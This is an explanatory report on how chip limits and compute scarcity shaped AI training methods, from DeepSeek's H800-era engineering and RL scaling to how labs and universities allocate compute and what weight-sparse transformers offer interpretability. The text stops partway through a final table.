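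Uneven answer lengths make the problem worse. If 90% of the answers in a batch finish within 4,000 tokens and the longest takes 14,336, the chips spend 72% of the generation time on a tenth or less of the batch. In the simplest set-up, the system can't update the weights until the last answer is complete.

Many developers therefore split their chips into generators, which write answers, and trainers, which update the weights. Each group can then run software suited to its task, and neither has to sit idle while the other works, though the total amount of work stays the same. In Iso and colleagues' first set-up, generation took 72% of each step, so dividing the 32 GPUs in proportion would give about 23 to generation and 9 to the rest of the work.

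The drawback is that generators work with slightly outdated weights. Khatri and colleagues compared two ways of handling this. In the more common method, the generators complete a large set of answers, and the trainers then make several updates from it. In PipelineRL, the trainers send out new weights after every update, and the generators switch to them in the middle of an answer while keeping the key-value cache from the old weights. A single answer can therefore come from two versions of the model. Both methods levelled off at about the same score, but PipelineRL reached it with much less compute because the chips spent less time idle. It worked best when the trainers could get up to eight updates ahead of the generators.

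A second problem is that generators and trainers use different kernels, each tuned for its own job, so they calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. The PPO and GRPO objectives divide one of these probabilities by the other, which carries the mismatch into the training signal. When Khatri and colleagues did the last layer's calculation in 32 bits in both the generator and the trainer, the score the model was approaching rose from 0.52 to 0.61. DeepSeek went further for its 2026 models, with kernels that give bit-for-bit identical results in training and in use, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The company had to give up some standard ways of speeding up small batches and write new code to recover the lost speed.

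The scheduling of a shared cluster can affect what a model learns. On DeepSeek's cluster, an urgent job can interrupt generation. If the system restarted unfinished answers from the beginning, short answers would be more likely to finish before an interruption, and the model would learn to write shorter ones. DeepSeek saves every token as soon as the model writes it, so an interrupted answer can resume where it stopped.

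### What large reinforcement learning runs show

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips to find out which reinforcement learning recipes keep improving with more compute. They fitted this curve to each run:

> score = R + (A − R) ÷ (1 + (M ÷ C)^B)

R is the score before training, C is the compute spent so far, and A is the ceiling the score approaches. M is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. If B is 1, a run achieves half of the possible gain when C equals M, three-quarters at 3M, and nine-tenths at 9M.

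The curve shows how fast a recipe learns separately from how well it eventually performs. In a hypothetical example, two recipes both start at 0.2, with B equal to 1. The first gets halfway to its ceiling of 0.52 in 2,000 GPU-hours, while the second takes 4,000 GPU-hours to get halfway to its higher ceiling of 0.61.

| GPU-hours | Score with the first recipe | Score with the second recipe |
|---|---|---|
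| 2,000 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| 16,000 | 0.48 | 0.53 |

The second recipe overtakes the first after about 5,100 hours, so a team with a budget of only 2,000 hours would be right to choose the first. Khatri and colleagues found similar reversals among real recipes. The loss formula and the batch size changed the ceiling, while most other common choices, such as how to scale the advantages, mainly changed the speed.

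The ScaleRL recipe combines the best options. In the longest run, on an 8-billion-parameter model, the curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the results up to 100,000. Model size also mattered. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), a survey, notes that a larger mixture-of-experts model matched the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

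This is good evidence that a moderately long run can stand in for a very long one. It's less clear how far the finding extends beyond mathematics, because most experiments used maths problems with checkable answers, and the test questions came from the same collection as the training questions. The early part of a run is also no use for prediction. The fits generally left out the first 1,500 GPU-hours, and some choices became unstable only after about 4,000.

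### What the H800 changed

The H800, Nvidia's export version of the H100, has the same 80 gigabytes of memory but slower links inside a server. Zhao and colleagues also mention slower 64-bit arithmetic, which hardly matters for AI. DeepSeek also had fewer chips than the largest companies. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) reports that training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.788 million GPU-hours, or about 57 days on its 2,048 GPUs.

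The slower links most directly affected how DeepSeek divided the model between chips. One common method, tensor parallelism, splits each weight matrix across several chips, which must then combine their partial results in every layer. Zhao and colleagues avoided it in training because the H800's links made it inefficient. Instead, they gave each group of chips a few whole layers and spread each layer's experts over 64 GPUs in eight servers. To make this fit in memory, they also had to save space elsewhere, for example by recalculating some activations in the backward pass instead of storing them.

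This arrangement sends a lot of data between servers. Each token in V3 goes to 8 of 256 experts, which could be on eight different servers, but DeepSeek limited each token to at most four servers. The sender transmits one copy to each server over the slower network between servers, and the faster links inside the server pass it on to the right chips. For a token that would otherwise go to eight servers, the limit halves the traffic between servers. If the model picked experts at random without the limit, a token would need about 5.3 servers on average, so the usual saving would be at least a quarter.

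The H800's reduced link speed doesn't directly explain limited routing, although the method is often described as a response to export rules. Each H800 had 50 gigabytes per second between servers and 200 in each direction inside a server, a ratio of 4 to 1. With the H100's full links, the ratio would be 9 to 1, and sending one copy of each token to a server and sharing it there would make even more sense. The H800 did influence the details of the method. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the links inside a server were fast enough to pass each token to an average of 3.2 experts without delay, and faster links would have allowed more.

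Even with limited routing, communication took about as long as arithmetic, so a GPU that did one after the other would have had its processors idle about half the time. DeepSeek's solution, DualPipe, pairs a batch in its forward pass with another in its backward pass, so that one batch's data travels between chips while the other is being computed. At best, this doubles the speed. However, up to 20 of each GPU's 132 processors had to handle data transfers, and DualPipe keeps two copies of the model's parameters. According to the review, other researchers later showed how to eliminate the second copy.

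Training in 8 bits saves arithmetic time, memory and communication. DeepSeek sent tokens to their experts in 8 bits, which halved the traffic compared with 16 bits. But the H800's Tensor Cores kept only about 14 bits of precision when adding up 8-bit products, too few for long sums. DeepSeek moved the partial sums to the general-purpose cores after every 128 products and continued in 32 bits. It also gave each small group of numbers its own scale factor. Zhao and colleagues describe the low precision as a limit of Nvidia's whole Hopper generation, which includes the H100, so companies with unrestricted chips had the same problem.

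### Compressing the key-value cache

DeepSeek's best-known saving is in the memory used during generation. In a standard transformer, every attention head stores its own key and value for every earlier token. Many models now use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one key and value. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention instead stores one short list of numbers per token in each layer and uses learned matrices to recover what each head needs. This takes extra arithmetic but reduces the data the chip has to hold and read.

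Zhao and colleagues compared the cache sizes of three models, with each cache stored in 16-bit numbers. The last column uses their figures to calculate the cache size for a text of 131,072 tokens, a common upper limit for models of that period.

| Model | Cache per token | Cache for 131,072 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70 KB | 9.2 GB |
| Qwen-2.5 72B (Alibaba) | 328 KB | 43 GB |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 516 KB | 68 GB |

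V3's cache stores 576 numbers for each token in each of 61 layers, at 2 bytes per number. Leaving out model weights, one long conversation with Llama 3.1 405B would nearly fill an 80-gigabyte chip, while the same chip could hold eight such conversations with V3. According to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), V3's method shrinks the cache by up to 93.3%. Smaller caches also help reinforcement learning, because generators can write more answers in parallel.

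Zhao and colleagues attribute this choice to a problem that every developer faces: models' demand for memory grows by more than 1,000% a year, while the capacity of fast memory grows by less than 50%. The H800's cuts don't explain the choice, because they didn't affect the chip's memory.

Sorting the choices by the limit they ease shows how few depend directly on the export version of the chip:

| DeepSeek's choice | Limit it eases | Effect of the H800's cuts on that limit |
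|---|---|---|
| No tensor parallelism in training | Links inside a server | Direct |
| At most four servers per token | Links between servers | Indirect, through the way DeepSeek divided the model |
| Communication during arithmetic | Both kinds of link | Partly direct |
| 8-bit training | Arithmetic, memory and links | Small |
| Compressed key-value cache | Memory capacity and bandwidth | None |

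Having few chips made every saving more valuable to DeepSeek, but it gave the company no particular reason to save memory rather than arithmetic.

### DeepSeek-V4 and Huawei's chips

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026. The larger version has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token, and handles texts of up to a million tokens. V3's cache would take about 70 gigabytes at that length. V4 saves memory by merging tokens. Some layers combine every 4 tokens into one cache entry and look up only the most relevant entries. Others combine every 128 tokens into one entry. Each layer also keeps the latest 128 tokens uncompressed so the model doesn't lose nearby detail. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that, at a million tokens, the cache is a tenth the size of that of its predecessor, V3.2, and each new token takes 27% as much arithmetic.

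V4 dropped the limit on how many servers a token can reach. DeepSeek redesigned how it divides work between chips and now processes the experts in small waves, so that one wave calculates while the data for the next is on its way. According to the report, this hides communication completely if there is at least one gigabyte per second of link bandwidth for about every 6.1 trillion operations per second. By that rule, an H800 running 8-bit arithmetic at its peak would need about 320 gigabytes per second, more than its 200 but less than the H100's 450. Real programs run below the peak and need less. DeepSeek had spent years working around slow links, but it advises chipmakers not to add bandwidth beyond what this rule requires.

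V4's last training stage also saves memory by doing extra arithmetic. DeepSeek used GRPO to train separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding, then trained one student model to imitate more than ten of these teachers. The student learns from each teacher's probabilities for all of the roughly 128,000 tokens in the vocabulary. Storing all these probabilities would take too much space, so DeepSeek stores the teacher's final hidden state, which has 7,168 numbers in the larger model, and recalculates the probabilities when it needs them. This cuts the storage by a factor of about 18.

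The wave method sped up V4 by 1.5 to 1.73 times on ordinary workloads, on both Nvidia GPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei's part in training the model is less certain. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek unveils new AI model tailored for Huawei chips* quotes Huawei as saying that its chips did some of the training, but doesn't give the amount. In June, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026) reported a claim by the Shenzhen government that about 1,000 Ascend 910C chips had carried out post-training that updated all of V4's parameters. The claim is plausible in terms of memory, because at 16 bytes per parameter the weights, gradients and optimiser records would need 25.6 terabytes, or about 26 gigabytes per chip. But post-training is usually much shorter than pretraining. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance*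 (Feng, 2026), which covered the same event, reported that Chinese chipmakers had succeeded in running models but were still struggling with training.

The software has moved faster. At the end of September, DeepSeek released Ascend versions of several of its kernel libraries. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, see this as an exchange between Huawei, which has no leading AI laboratory, and DeepSeek, which can't buy the compute it needs. They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2027 or 2028. In November, TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) relayed a Chinese newspaper's report, based on unnamed industry sources, that DeepSeek would train its next model on Ascend. A month later, DeepSeek published the code it uses to serve V4.1 Flash on those chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference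 code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026).

### Did export controls cause these methods?

DeepSeek's methods may be workarounds that only make sense on restricted chips, or general improvements that a company under pressure found or published sooner. Developers with better chips are likely to adopt general improvements but not workarounds, which DeepSeek itself is likely to abandon once the restriction no longer matters.

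Limited routing looks most like a workaround, since V4 dropped it, but it addressed slow links between servers, a problem for almost everyone. DeepSeek's earlier model, V2, had a similar limit. But V2 appeared in 2024, after the first US export controls of October 2022, so it doesn't show that the idea was independent of them.

The history of the key-value cache is better evidence for general improvement than for the influence of US chip export controls. Noam Shazeer, then at Google, proposed sharing one set of keys and values among all attention heads in 2019, three years before the controls. Meta used grouped-query attention in Llama 3.1 405B even though it had one of the world's largest clusters. DeepSeek's compression is more effective, but it addresses a problem that well-supplied companies were already working on.

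8-bit training also fits this pattern. Nvidia offered software for it before DeepSeek-V3, but Zhao and colleagues say no large open model had been trained that way. By September 2025, Nvidia's researchers were calling it widely adopted. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* claims that DualPipe has an advantage even without heavy communication, which suggests that it is useful beyond the H800 too.

The best evidence that GRPO appeals even to companies with ample chips comes from Meta. DeepSeek had defended the method partly by citing its limited resources, but Khatri and colleagues at Meta had no such limits and still started from an algorithm much like it, without a value model. Like several other large projects, they also left out the penalty for drifting from the reference model. They later replaced GRPO's loss formula because other formulas reached a higher performance ceiling, but their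 final recipe, ScaleRL, still compares answers within a group.

However, even with plenty of chips, Meta has limited memory and bandwidth on each GPU relative to its arithmetic capacity, and a value model takes up the same share of them. Meta's choice therefore counts against the idea that export controls made GRPO worthwhile, but it fits the broader claim that the balance of resources on modern chips favours methods that save memory. Other teams may also have used GRPO for convenience, since DeepSeek published its models and much of its code, and the method was well documented and already worked.

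Publication dates don't reliably show who found a method first. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose little about how they train their largest models, and they may have used some of the same techniques before others published them. A company that publishes its engineering will look more inventive than one that keeps it secret, regardless of which chips each has.

A controlled comparison would separate the two explanations much better. Someone would train the same model with and without a given method, once on H800s and once on H100s, and calculate

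> effect of the restriction = saving on H800s − saving on H100s

Limited routing would be mostly a workaround if it cut training time by 30% on H800s but only 5% on H100s, and a general improvement if the H100 saving were 28%. A smaller model is enough for this comparison because link traffic and speed can be measured within a few training steps, although measuring the effect on quality would take longer runs. No such comparison seems to exist for V3's main methods.

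A V5 trained on Ascend would be a rougher test, because DeepSeek would be changing chips while keeping many of the same engineers and much of the same software. Methods that DeepSeek kept after the switch would look more general, while new ones that suited only Huawei's links and memory would show that the hardware had influenced the design. These effects would be hard to distinguish from ordinary progress between models unless DeepSeek also reported how the same design ran on Nvidia's chips, as it did for V4's wave method.

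## Who gets compute and which questions are studied

Researchers adapt how they train a model to limits on memory and bandwidth, but a shortage of chips affects which projects they start. An idea that suits the available accelerators can still go untested because someone else has priority in using them.

### The shortage of 2026

In autumn 2026, renting an Nvidia H100 on a one-year contract cost 60% more than a year earlier, although the chip dates from 2022 and hardware that old normally gets cheaper. The 60% figure comes from the consultancy SemiAnalysis, cited in a Wall Street Journal article that the Hindustan Times reprinted as *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*. In April, an analyst at the research firm Omdia had put the recent rise for Nvidia chips at about 48%, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges ‘Bubble’ Narrative*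 (2026).

Rents matter even to a company that owns its chips, because it could lease them to customers instead of using them. Suppose a project needs 1,000 H100s for three months. The company gives up about $4.4 million in rent at $2 per chip-hour, or $7 million at $3.20. If the project has a 5% chance of earning $100 million, its expected value is $5 million, so it's worth running at $2 but not at $3.20. A safe project with the same cost and an expected value of $10 million is worth running at either price. Higher rents therefore eliminate marginal projects first, and speculative research is often marginal because its value is uncertain and competitors may capture part of it.

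Contract terms can exclude a project that could afford the hourly price. Cloud providers now often demand multiyear commitments with up to 30% paid in advance. The Wall Street Journal describes a start-up that needed 120 GPUs for a two-month training run in 2025 and couldn't find a suitable contract. At $2 per GPU per hour, that run would cost about $350,000. A two-year contract would cost $4.2 million, and the advance payment could be nearly $1.3 million. The start-up's backer, Y Combinator, later set up a shared cluster for the start-ups it funds.

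### Competition for chips at Google

Google designs its own TPUs and has more computing power than almost anyone, but it also sells access to those chips. By spring 2026, its cloud business had over $460 billion in contracted work still to deliver, nearly double the previous quarter's figure. A May 2026 Bloomberg article, which the Los Angeles Times ran as *Inside the AI compute crunch driving Google researchers to quit*, described how this affected the company's researchers.

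In summer 2025, Andrew Dai, then a researcher at Google's AI laboratory, photographed a board game and asked Gemini, the company's main model, who was winning. Neither Gemini nor rival models could answer correctly. Dai wanted to build a model that understood images better, but after talking to colleagues he concluded that he would never get enough compute for it at Google. He left and founded a start-up, Elorian, to build it. At Google, his project had to compete for compute with language and coding models that the company considered more urgent. Whether the hardware suited the work doesn't seem to have been the obstacle, since Gemini already handled images.

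Dai also told Bloomberg that a large training run in 2024 led Google to pause some research projects for about three months, and that some people abandoned their work as a result. He said researchers who want more compute now often choose short-term questions whose answers might go into the next version of Gemini. Tom McGrath, who left Google in 2023 and is now chief scientist at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, said that people who join the big training run get compute and promotions, while those who don't may get no accelerators.

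Ioannis Antonoglou, who worked on Gemini, thought that Google was giving too little compute to post-training, the stages after pretraining. He and a colleague left in 2024 because they expected reinforcement learning to be the next big advance. This neglected direction did become a major part of training, but that doesn't show that Google misjudged the odds at the time, or how far behind it fell.

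How a company allocates chips also affects which ideas get tested. Google Brain, which merged with DeepMind in 2023, gave each researcher credits to spend in an internal market, where the price of chips rose and fell with demand. Some researchers combined their credits, or used those of colleagues who were asleep or on holiday. The market let a few people test an idea that their managers thought was hopeless. Google still reserves some chips for individual researchers, but according to Dai that pool shrinks whenever the company trains a large model.

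Google replied that it has a "rigorous, ongoing process" for directing compute to its most important priorities, and that it balances current customers' needs against long-term research. The four Google researchers quoted by name in the article had all left for start-ups, so they have reasons to make independence look attractive, although Bloomberg also spoke to current employees. One of the four, Anna Goldie, said Google had offered her more compute to stay. She got about as much outside Google after her company raised $335 million. Leaving can therefore help researchers pursue an idea that investors like, but not if the idea has no obvious product.

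In October, the Wall Street Journal described another example. Noam Shazeer, one of the field's best-known researchers, who had proposed sharing keys and values among attention heads, returned to Google in 2024 as part of a $2.7 billion deal. Less than two years later, he told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's compute in favour of another project. He moved to OpenAI soon afterwards, though the article doesn't establish that he left because of the cut. It also reports, from unnamed sources, that co-founder Sergey Brin sometimes overrode the formal process to move compute to projects he favoured, and that Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind until August, was frustrated by how little went to long-term research. A junior researcher with an unusual architecture probably has little chance of getting compute if even Hassabis couldn't get the allocation he wanted.

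### How OpenAI used its compute

Researchers' complaints don't show how much compute goes to research overall. The best public figures are for OpenAI in 2024. The research organisation Epoch AI combined press reports of the company's finances with its own estimates of what the released models cost to train:

| Use | Estimated spending in 2024 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs of released models | $0.5 billion | About 7% |
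| Experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research | $4.5 billion | About two-thirds |
| Running models for users | $1.8 billion | About a quarter |

The reports drew on investor documents that included year-end projections, and Epoch had to guess how OpenAI spread some research costs over time. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found a similar pattern at two Chinese companies that had published their accounts. Final runs made up 22.6% of research and development compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI.

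Big training runs can temporarily crowd out other research even if these yearly totals don't show it. At $2 an hour per chip, OpenAI's $5 billion for research and development would rent the equivalent of about 285,000 H100s for a year. Epoch estimates that the final training run for GPT-4.5 used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for three to five and a half months. During those months, that run alone would have taken up roughly 14 to 35% of the research chips, enough to force other projects to wait.

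The category "experiments" is also broad and includes both small trial runs for the next flagship model and tests of new architectures. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how the money was split between them. A company could spend two-thirds of its compute on experiments and still test only variations on the transformer.

The division may have changed since 2024, as demand from users has grown. In early 2026, OpenAI scaled back its video generator, Sora, to free compute for its main services. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025, but a larger budget doesn't end the rationing if demand grows just as fast.

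### What universities can afford to train

Universities have far less compute than companies, which limits their ability to pursue ideas that companies pass over. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) studied 650 notable models and classed as large those in the top quarter for compute among models of their time. Academic laboratories produced about 65% of these large models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. Teams made up only of industry researchers produced 81% of them in 2022. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) reports that industry made nearly 90% of all notable models in 2024, and that Epoch AI identified none from academia.

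Besiroglu and colleagues also tested whether compute demands affect which topics academics study, using about 1.2 million publications from 2012 to 2021. When terms such as "GPU" and "distributed computing" became 10% more common in a topic's abstracts, the share of papers by purely academic teams fell by 1.73%. For language modelling, it fell by 2.76%. This fits with academics leaving compute-intensive topics, but companies may also have moved into those topics because they were profitable, which would lower the academic share even if no academics left.

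*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun et al., 2024) surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions about the computing hardware they could use. A typical researcher could get four GPUs for a few days at a time. Most respondents (85%) had no budget for cloud computing, and 66% rated their satisfaction with their institution's cluster at 3 out of 5 or lower. The sample was small and recruited informally, so the percentages are rough.

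The team then measured how long it would take to train well-known models on such hardware. Pythia-1B, a transformer with a billion parameters, was originally trained in three days on 64 GPUs. On four A100s, it would take 41 days with default settings, or 18 with the best combination of existing efficiency methods. Academics can therefore pretrain more than many people assume. On the same four chips, a transformer with 2.8 billion parameters would take 71 days and a Mamba model of that size would take 133. Both figures assume each model's original training settings.

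But a fair comparison between methods needs several runs. Testing four designs with three random starting points each takes 12 runs. For a model the size of Pythia-1B, those runs would take 216 days on four A100s, even if nothing went wrong and nobody else needed the chips. Khandelwal and colleagues point out that research groups often skip such controlled experiments, and that this harms the field. CLIP, an OpenAI model from 2021, learned to match images with their captions. Researchers at first credited much of its success to its contrastive loss, the formula that rewards correct matches. About three years later, more careful experiments showed that the loss mattered less than they had thought. In the meantime, others had built on the method without knowing which part of it worked.

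### Is AI research getting narrower?

If expensive compute pushes researchers towards the same few questions, the range of topics in published work should shrink. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, tested this on an archive of 1.84 million preprints from all sciences. They identified the AI papers, used a statistical model to sort their abstracts into several hundred topics, and calculated diversity in three ways. One measure, Rao-Stirling diversity, adds up the following product for every pair of topics:

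> share of papers on one topic × share on the other × distance between the topics

If two topics are a distance of 1 apart, the product is 0.25 when each has half the papers and 0.09 when one has 90% and the other 10%. The measure is therefore highest when research is spread evenly over topics that have little in common.

On this measure, diversity rose strongly after 2012 and levelled off from about 2017. Klinger and colleagues call this stagnation, and the evidence for a decline is weaker. In samples of equal size, papers involving companies were less diverse than other papers on all three measures. Companies concentrated on language, vision, recommendation systems and large-scale computing, and did relatively little work on symbolic methods or the social effects of AI. But when the team compared individual organisations and adjusted for how much each one published, many of the estimated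 differences between companies and other institutions were too imprecise to rule out zero. Some of the narrowest institutions were leading American universities, including MIT and Stanford, so company ownership can't fully explain why some institutions' research is narrow.

The data end in August 2020, before the current shortage. The study also can't distinguish a field that has abandoned good ideas from one that has sensibly dropped bad ones, because diversity would fall in both cases.

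More recent evidence suggests that researchers can still do influential work with little compute. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) examined 13,921 papers from three leading conferences on language processing. From 2020 to 2023, the 20% of papers that used the most powerful hardware accounted for 84 to 90% of all reported GPU capability, but only 27 to 32% of citations. Ten times as much hardware was associated with a rise of only 3.5 percentage points in a paper's citation ranking among papers from the same year and topic.

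Only 38.5% of the papers fully reported their hardware, and the measure ignores how long the chips ran. More importantly, comparing papers within a topic can't show whether compute determined who entered that topic. The most powerful hardware was concentrated in work on agents, code and language modelling, often with industry involvement. The median paper in 2025 reported 1,248 trillion operations per second, equivalent to four A100s. Researchers can evidently publish good papers with that much hardware, but only on questions that don't require more.

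### What researchers say held them back

The strongest evidence against compute as the main constraint comes from a survey of AI researchers in the United States, published in 2023 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) analyses 410 complete and 123 partial responses. Respondents had rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or available researchers than for lack of compute. When asked what they would do first if their project's budget doubled, 52% said they would hire people, and only about a fifth said they would buy compute. Academics didn't report using significantly fewer GPU-hours than industry researchers on their most compute-intensive project, though their GPUs may have been slower.

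In the previous two years, 76% of respondents had at least sometimes revised a project because they lacked compute, about as often as they had for lack of researchers. The heaviest users of compute were also the most worried about future access. The survey suggests that a shortage of compute more often leads researchers to shrink or redesign a project than to abandon it.

But the survey measures how compute constrains the projects researchers seriously consider, so it can miss the effect on which projects come to mind. People rarely plan projects they know they can't run. Someone with four GPUs who never considers pretraining a new architecture won't report rejecting it for lack of compute, and may truthfully answer that finding good colleagues is the bigger problem.

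The survey is also old. CSET collected the answers in mid-2022, before ChatGPT, and fewer than 2% of the roughly 31,000 people on its contact list responded. In The Hill's *To promote AI effectively, policymakers must look beyond ChatGPT*, Micah Musser, who led the study, argued that language models were an expensive exception in a much wider field. That was a fair reading in 2023, but they have since become a large part of the field. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that papers on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots, rose from 2% of papers at eight major conferences in 2022 to 35% in 2024.

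Hao and colleagues also surveyed 229 first authors, the largest recent survey on the subject. Accepted papers used a median of four GPUs, and only pretraining work used significantly more than other kinds. Among authors whose answers could be compared with their published papers, 46% had used more GPUs than they reported in the paper, partly for experiments that they left out. The survey focused on the resources behind finished papers and didn't repeat CSET's question about which plans people changed, so how researchers would answer that question today is unknown.

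### Ideas that only work at scale

Small budgets do the most damage when a method's benefit appears only in large models. Suppose the avoidable part of the loss falls with compute, C, as follows:

> ordinary method: C^(−0.10)
>
> new method: 1.10 × C^(−0.12)

| Compute | Ordinary method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 10,000 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

The new method is 10% worse in the smallest run and doesn't catch up until the run uses about 117 times as much compute. A team that has enough compute for only one small run will drop it. If the team can also do a run ten times larger, it will see the gap shrink to 5% and might extrapolate that the new method will eventually win. Seeing this trend takes careful measurement, because random variation or poor settings can easily hide a difference of a few per cent.

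Results from small models can't be extrapolated to larger ones if a method only helps models above some threshold of ability. With GRPO, for example, a model learns nothing from a question if all its answers are wrong. Suppose each model gives 16 answers to each of 1,000 questions. A small model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts will get at least one correct answer on about two questions, while a larger model that succeeds 5% of the time will do so on about 560. A researcher who has only the small model could reasonably conclude that the method is useless.

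*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute researchers used to develop 36 pretraining innovations found in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half needed no more arithmetic than training GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and about half needed no more hardware than eight H100 GPUs. A quarter needed almost no arithmetic, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation, which researchers could check without a full training run. Barnett concludes that limits on compute, including export controls, are unlikely on their own to slow algorithmic progress much.

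Some of the most important ideas took very little compute. The last column gives Barnett's estimates as time on a single H100 at its full 16-bit speed, though real training would take several times as long.

| Innovation | FLOP in the original experiments | Time on one H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, a way to split text into tokens (2016) | 9 × 10^18 | 2.5 hours |
| The transformer (2017) | 4 × 10^19 | 11 hours |
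| FlashAttention (2022) | 6.2 × 10^20 | 7 days |

These are good counterexamples to the claim that only rich laboratories can make major discoveries. But the estimates leave out failed experiments, earlier work and later tests at larger scale. Barnett also chose innovations that developers had already adopted in large models. A method that looks bad in small runs can't appear on his list if nobody pays for a large run. The list shows that many useful ideas can be found with little compute, but it doesn't measure how many ideas people have missed because finding them takes a lot of compute.

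Cheap discoveries may also be getting rarer. Among innovations that needed a meaningful amount of compute, the amount required grew about 2.5-fold a year, while the compute a dollar buys grew only about 1.3-fold, so the typical cost nearly doubled each year. If the trend continued, the median innovation in this group would require 10^24 FLOP in 2028. At full speed, a cluster of 1,000 H100s could do that in about 12 days, while an academic with four H100s would need eight years.

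Researchers with small budgets can avoid much of this cost if their idea applies to a finished model. They can download an open-weight model, one whose parameters the developer has published, and try a new way of fine-tuning or running it. Google released its language model BERT in 2018, and the number of papers studying it at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, according to Besiroglu and colleagues. In Hao and colleagues' sample, 49% of papers were about running models, 36% about training them further, and 13% about pretraining. Researchers usually can't test a new architecture by starting from published weights, because those weights belong to the old one.

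## How hardware-favoured architectures affect interpretability and visible reasoning

Safety researchers mostly have to study the architectures that companies choose to train. They can check how a model reaches an answer by examining its internal calculations or by reading the reasoning it writes down. Accelerators seem to have made the first method harder and the second easier. They favour dense matrices, which make the internal calculations hard to follow, but also models that do their longest reasoning in text.

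### Why dense networks are hard to interpret

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of which internal steps lead a model to its output. Single neurons are hard to interpret because most neurons in a language model respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features (such as "this text is in French") than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons, so that each neuron contributes to many features.

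Dense weights also make models harder to interpret. In a layer with a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, every output depends on all 4,096 inputs, so there are about 16.8 million paths leading back from one output through two such layers. If only one weight in 1,000 were non-zero, each output would depend on about four inputs, and there would be about 16 paths.

### Weight-sparse transformers

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained models with very few connections. After each optimiser step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They reduced the number of weights kept over roughly the first half of training, until the sparsest models had about one non-zero weight in 1,000. They also kept only the largest quarter of the activations at various points in the network. They trained all the models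 on Python code, and most had eight layers.

The team then wrote 20 simple coding tasks, each with two possible next tokens. One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Another was to track whether a variable held text or a set, which affects the code that follows. For each task, the team searched for the smallest circuit (a group of neurons and connections) that could meet a fixed performance standard with everything else frozen at its average value. At equal pretraining loss, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than the dense model's. Disabling a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact badly hurt performance on its task.

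The circuit for closing strings is small enough to describe in full:

1. In the first feed-forward layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal as a key, which directs the final token's attention to the opening mark.
3. The head copies the second neuron's signal as the value, which determines the closing mark.

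This takes nine connections, out of 41 that link these components to the rest of the network.

A second circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the whole text. The team therefore expected long lists to dilute the signal and cause mistakes. Long lists did cause mistakes, even in the complete model, and dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. Predicting a new error is stronger evidence for the team's description of the circuit than fitting the examples used to find it.

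But the team studied just three circuits by hand, choosing ones that looked simple, and each took about a day. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a replication from the Anthropic Fellows Program, reproduces the main results but presents evidence that the circuits don't match the model's true computations. The smallest set of parts that can do a task may not be the set the model normally uses.

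In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed weights one at a time, without choosing tasks in advance. They had a language model write a short rule for when each weight mattered, then checked the rule on new text. The rules held up reliably for 15% and 9.6% of the non-zero weights in two sparse models, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense ones. Sparse training helped, but most non-zero weights in the sparse models still had no short, reliable description.

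### Why weight-sparse models cost so much

Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Their appendix on scaling and their list of limitations describe several causes, only some of which come from the chip:

| Cause | Where it arises | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered weights don't suit Tensor Cores | Chip | Slower general-purpose cores, fixed patterns of zeros |
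| Finding the largest values takes a long time | Software | A faster search for the cut-off |
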